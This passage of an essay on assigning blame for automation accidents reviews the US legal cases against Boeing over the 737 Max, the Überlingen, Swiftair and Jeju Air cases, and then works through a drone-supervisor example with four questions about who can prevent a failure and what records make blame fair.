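### The US cases against Boeing

The US criminal case concerned what Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, not whether the design was criminally dangerous. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government. Under an agreement made at the same time, Boeing could avoid prosecution by paying a settlement and doing more to obey anti-fraud laws. In 2024 prosecutors decided Boeing had broken this agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

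Under a new agreement in 2025, prosecutors dropped the charge. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms as a fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the victims' families, and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programmes. O'Connor said the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no power to refuse the dismissal. An appeals court upheld his decision in March 2026 and declined to rehear the case in May, as Curley (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

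O'Connor had also ruled that the 346 dead were victims of the alleged crime. According to the families' lawyer in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), O'Connor reasoned that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that prevented the crashes. This resembles the French court's causal chain, but the ruling decided the families' rights in the case, not Boeing's guilt.

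Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, a former Boeing technical pilot who had dealt with the FAA about training. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Boeing accepted liability in the families' civil suits over the Ethiopian Airlines crash, so the jury that awarded nearly $50 million to the family of one passenger, Samya Stumo, decided only the amount. Stumo's mother objects that accepting liability spared Boeing a trial that might have revealed who in the company was responsible, according to Fraternité's *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme*. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reports that in August another family was preparing to ask a third jury for damages.

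| Proceeding | People | Companies | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| French appeal judgment | No individual on trial; the presiding judge held nothing against the pilots | Air France and Airbus guilty of manslaughter, pending their challenge | Faulted the warning display and the severity rating |
| US criminal case against Boeing | No individual charged in this case; Forkner acquitted separately | Charge dismissed after a financial agreement | No ruling on whether MCAS was safe |
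| US damages trials over the Ethiopian crash | No finding about individuals | Boeing accepted liability | Not in dispute at trial |

### Does blame stay with the nearest human?

After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court also held people beyond the nearest operator responsible, convicting four managers of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide. One controller had been handling two workstations that night while a colleague rested, a practice the company tolerated.

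On 28 September 2026 a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of manslaughter over a 2014 crash in Mali that killed 116 people. The crew hadn't switched on the anti-icing system. Ice formed in pressure sensors, the engines automatically lost power, and the aircraft stalled. The court rejected some criticisms of the crew's training but found that the captain's skills had not been properly checked and that the crew had flown too few refresher flights after a break. HotNews.ro's *O companie aviatică din Europa găsită vinovată pentru omor din culpă* reports that Swiftair had ten days to appeal.

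These cases show that courts can look beyond the person at the controls, but they are a poor test of whether courts usually do. The pilots of the Air France, Boeing and Swiftair flights were dead, so prosecutors couldn't charge them, whereas the supervisor in Tempe was alive and was the only one charged. Famous cases also can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. Even when a company is blamed, it can take a long time, as it did for flight 447 (almost 17 years) and Swiftair (12 years).

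### Four questions for each failure

A designer can reduce this problem by working out responsibility before an accident. For each foreseeable failure, the designer should ask:

1. Who could prevent it or limit the harm?
2. What does each of them know, or what should they find out?
3. What authority do they have, and how much time to use it?
4. Would the record show the answers?

If nobody has the knowledge, authority and time to deal with the failure, the design needs to change. This requirement goes further than the tracing condition, which one person can meet by understanding the system and accepting responsibility for it.

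Suppose a remote supervisor watches 12 delivery drones. A squall triggers alerts on four of them at once, and each needs a new route within 100 seconds. The supervisor works without a break and takes 30 seconds to understand and resolve each alert. The first three drones get their routes after 30, 60 and 90 seconds. The fourth hits a roof before the supervisor can finish rerouting it at 120 seconds.

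An investigator who looked only at the supervisor's screen would see three alerts answered and one missed. The four questions give a fuller picture:

| Person | Could they have prevented the crash? | What they knew | Authority and time | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Only by letting another drone fail | That four drones needed help | Could reroute three in time | Screen recording and response times |
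| Staffing manager | Yes, by adding a second supervisor | Trials showed 30 seconds per alert, and squalls often affect several drones | Controlled the rota for months beforehand | Rota, trial results and messages |
| Software designer | Yes, by making drones land safely if nobody responds | That supervisors might be busy | Had months to add this | Design decisions and test reports |
| Regulator | Yes, by setting a lower limit on drones per supervisor | What the company submitted | Could refuse approval | Application and reasons for approval |

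In general, a supervisor can handle *n* simultaneous alerts only if:

n × time per alert ≤ time available

Here, 4 × 30 is 120, which exceeds 100, so no order of work could have saved all four drones. The fault therefore lies with the staffing decision, since the manager had reason to expect four alerts at once and could have added another supervisor. If the manager had asked for another supervisor and a director had refused to pay for one, the director would bear more of the blame.

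If each alert took only 20 seconds, the supervisor could have dealt with all four in 80 seconds. An investigator would then have to find out why the supervisor missed one. The supervisor might have been reading messages on their phone, or the software might have hidden the fourth alert behind the third. The supervisor might also have been in the eleventh hour of a shift, in which case the investigator would have to examine staffing.

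Even when losing one drone is unavoidable, the supervisor may be responsible for which drone they leave until last. If the screen clearly showed that one drone was above a playground and the others were above empty fields, the supervisor should have dealt with that drone first. Several people can also be at fault for the same crash. If a manager provides too few supervisors and one of them ignores the screen, neither person's failure excuses the other's.

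### Records that make blame fair

Flight recorders provide a far more detailed record of what happened in the cockpit than exists for design meetings held years earlier. This difference alone can push blame towards the crew. Even the cockpit record may be incomplete, as it was for the flight director's indications on flight 447.

In the Swiftair case, the defence argued that nobody would ever know what the crew had said to each other, according to Boursorama's *Ouagadougou-Alger*. The court could still convict the airline because training records and rotas are available even if no recorder survives the crash.

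On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 crashed at Muan in South Korea after a bird strike, killing 179 people. Its recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash. Families of 53 victims are suing Boeing in the United States, partly because courts there can compel the company to hand over records. The families want its failure analyses, bird-strike tests and information about the autothrottle and emergency power, according to The Korea Times' *Why Jeju Air crash victims' families are taking Boeing to US courts* (2026). They expect Boeing may try to move the case to Korea.

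For the drone supervisor, a fair record would include:

- what the screen showed, when each alert appeared and when the supervisor responded
- how many drones the supervisor was watching and how long they had been on duty
- the software version and its settings
- who approved the number of drones per supervisor, on what evidence and over whose objections

An independent body should hold a copy of the logs that the company can't alter, because the company might later be a defendant. The company shouldn't use the logs to punish every slow response. Supervisors who expect punishment may stop reporting near misses, and managers need those reports to learn when one person is watching too many drones.
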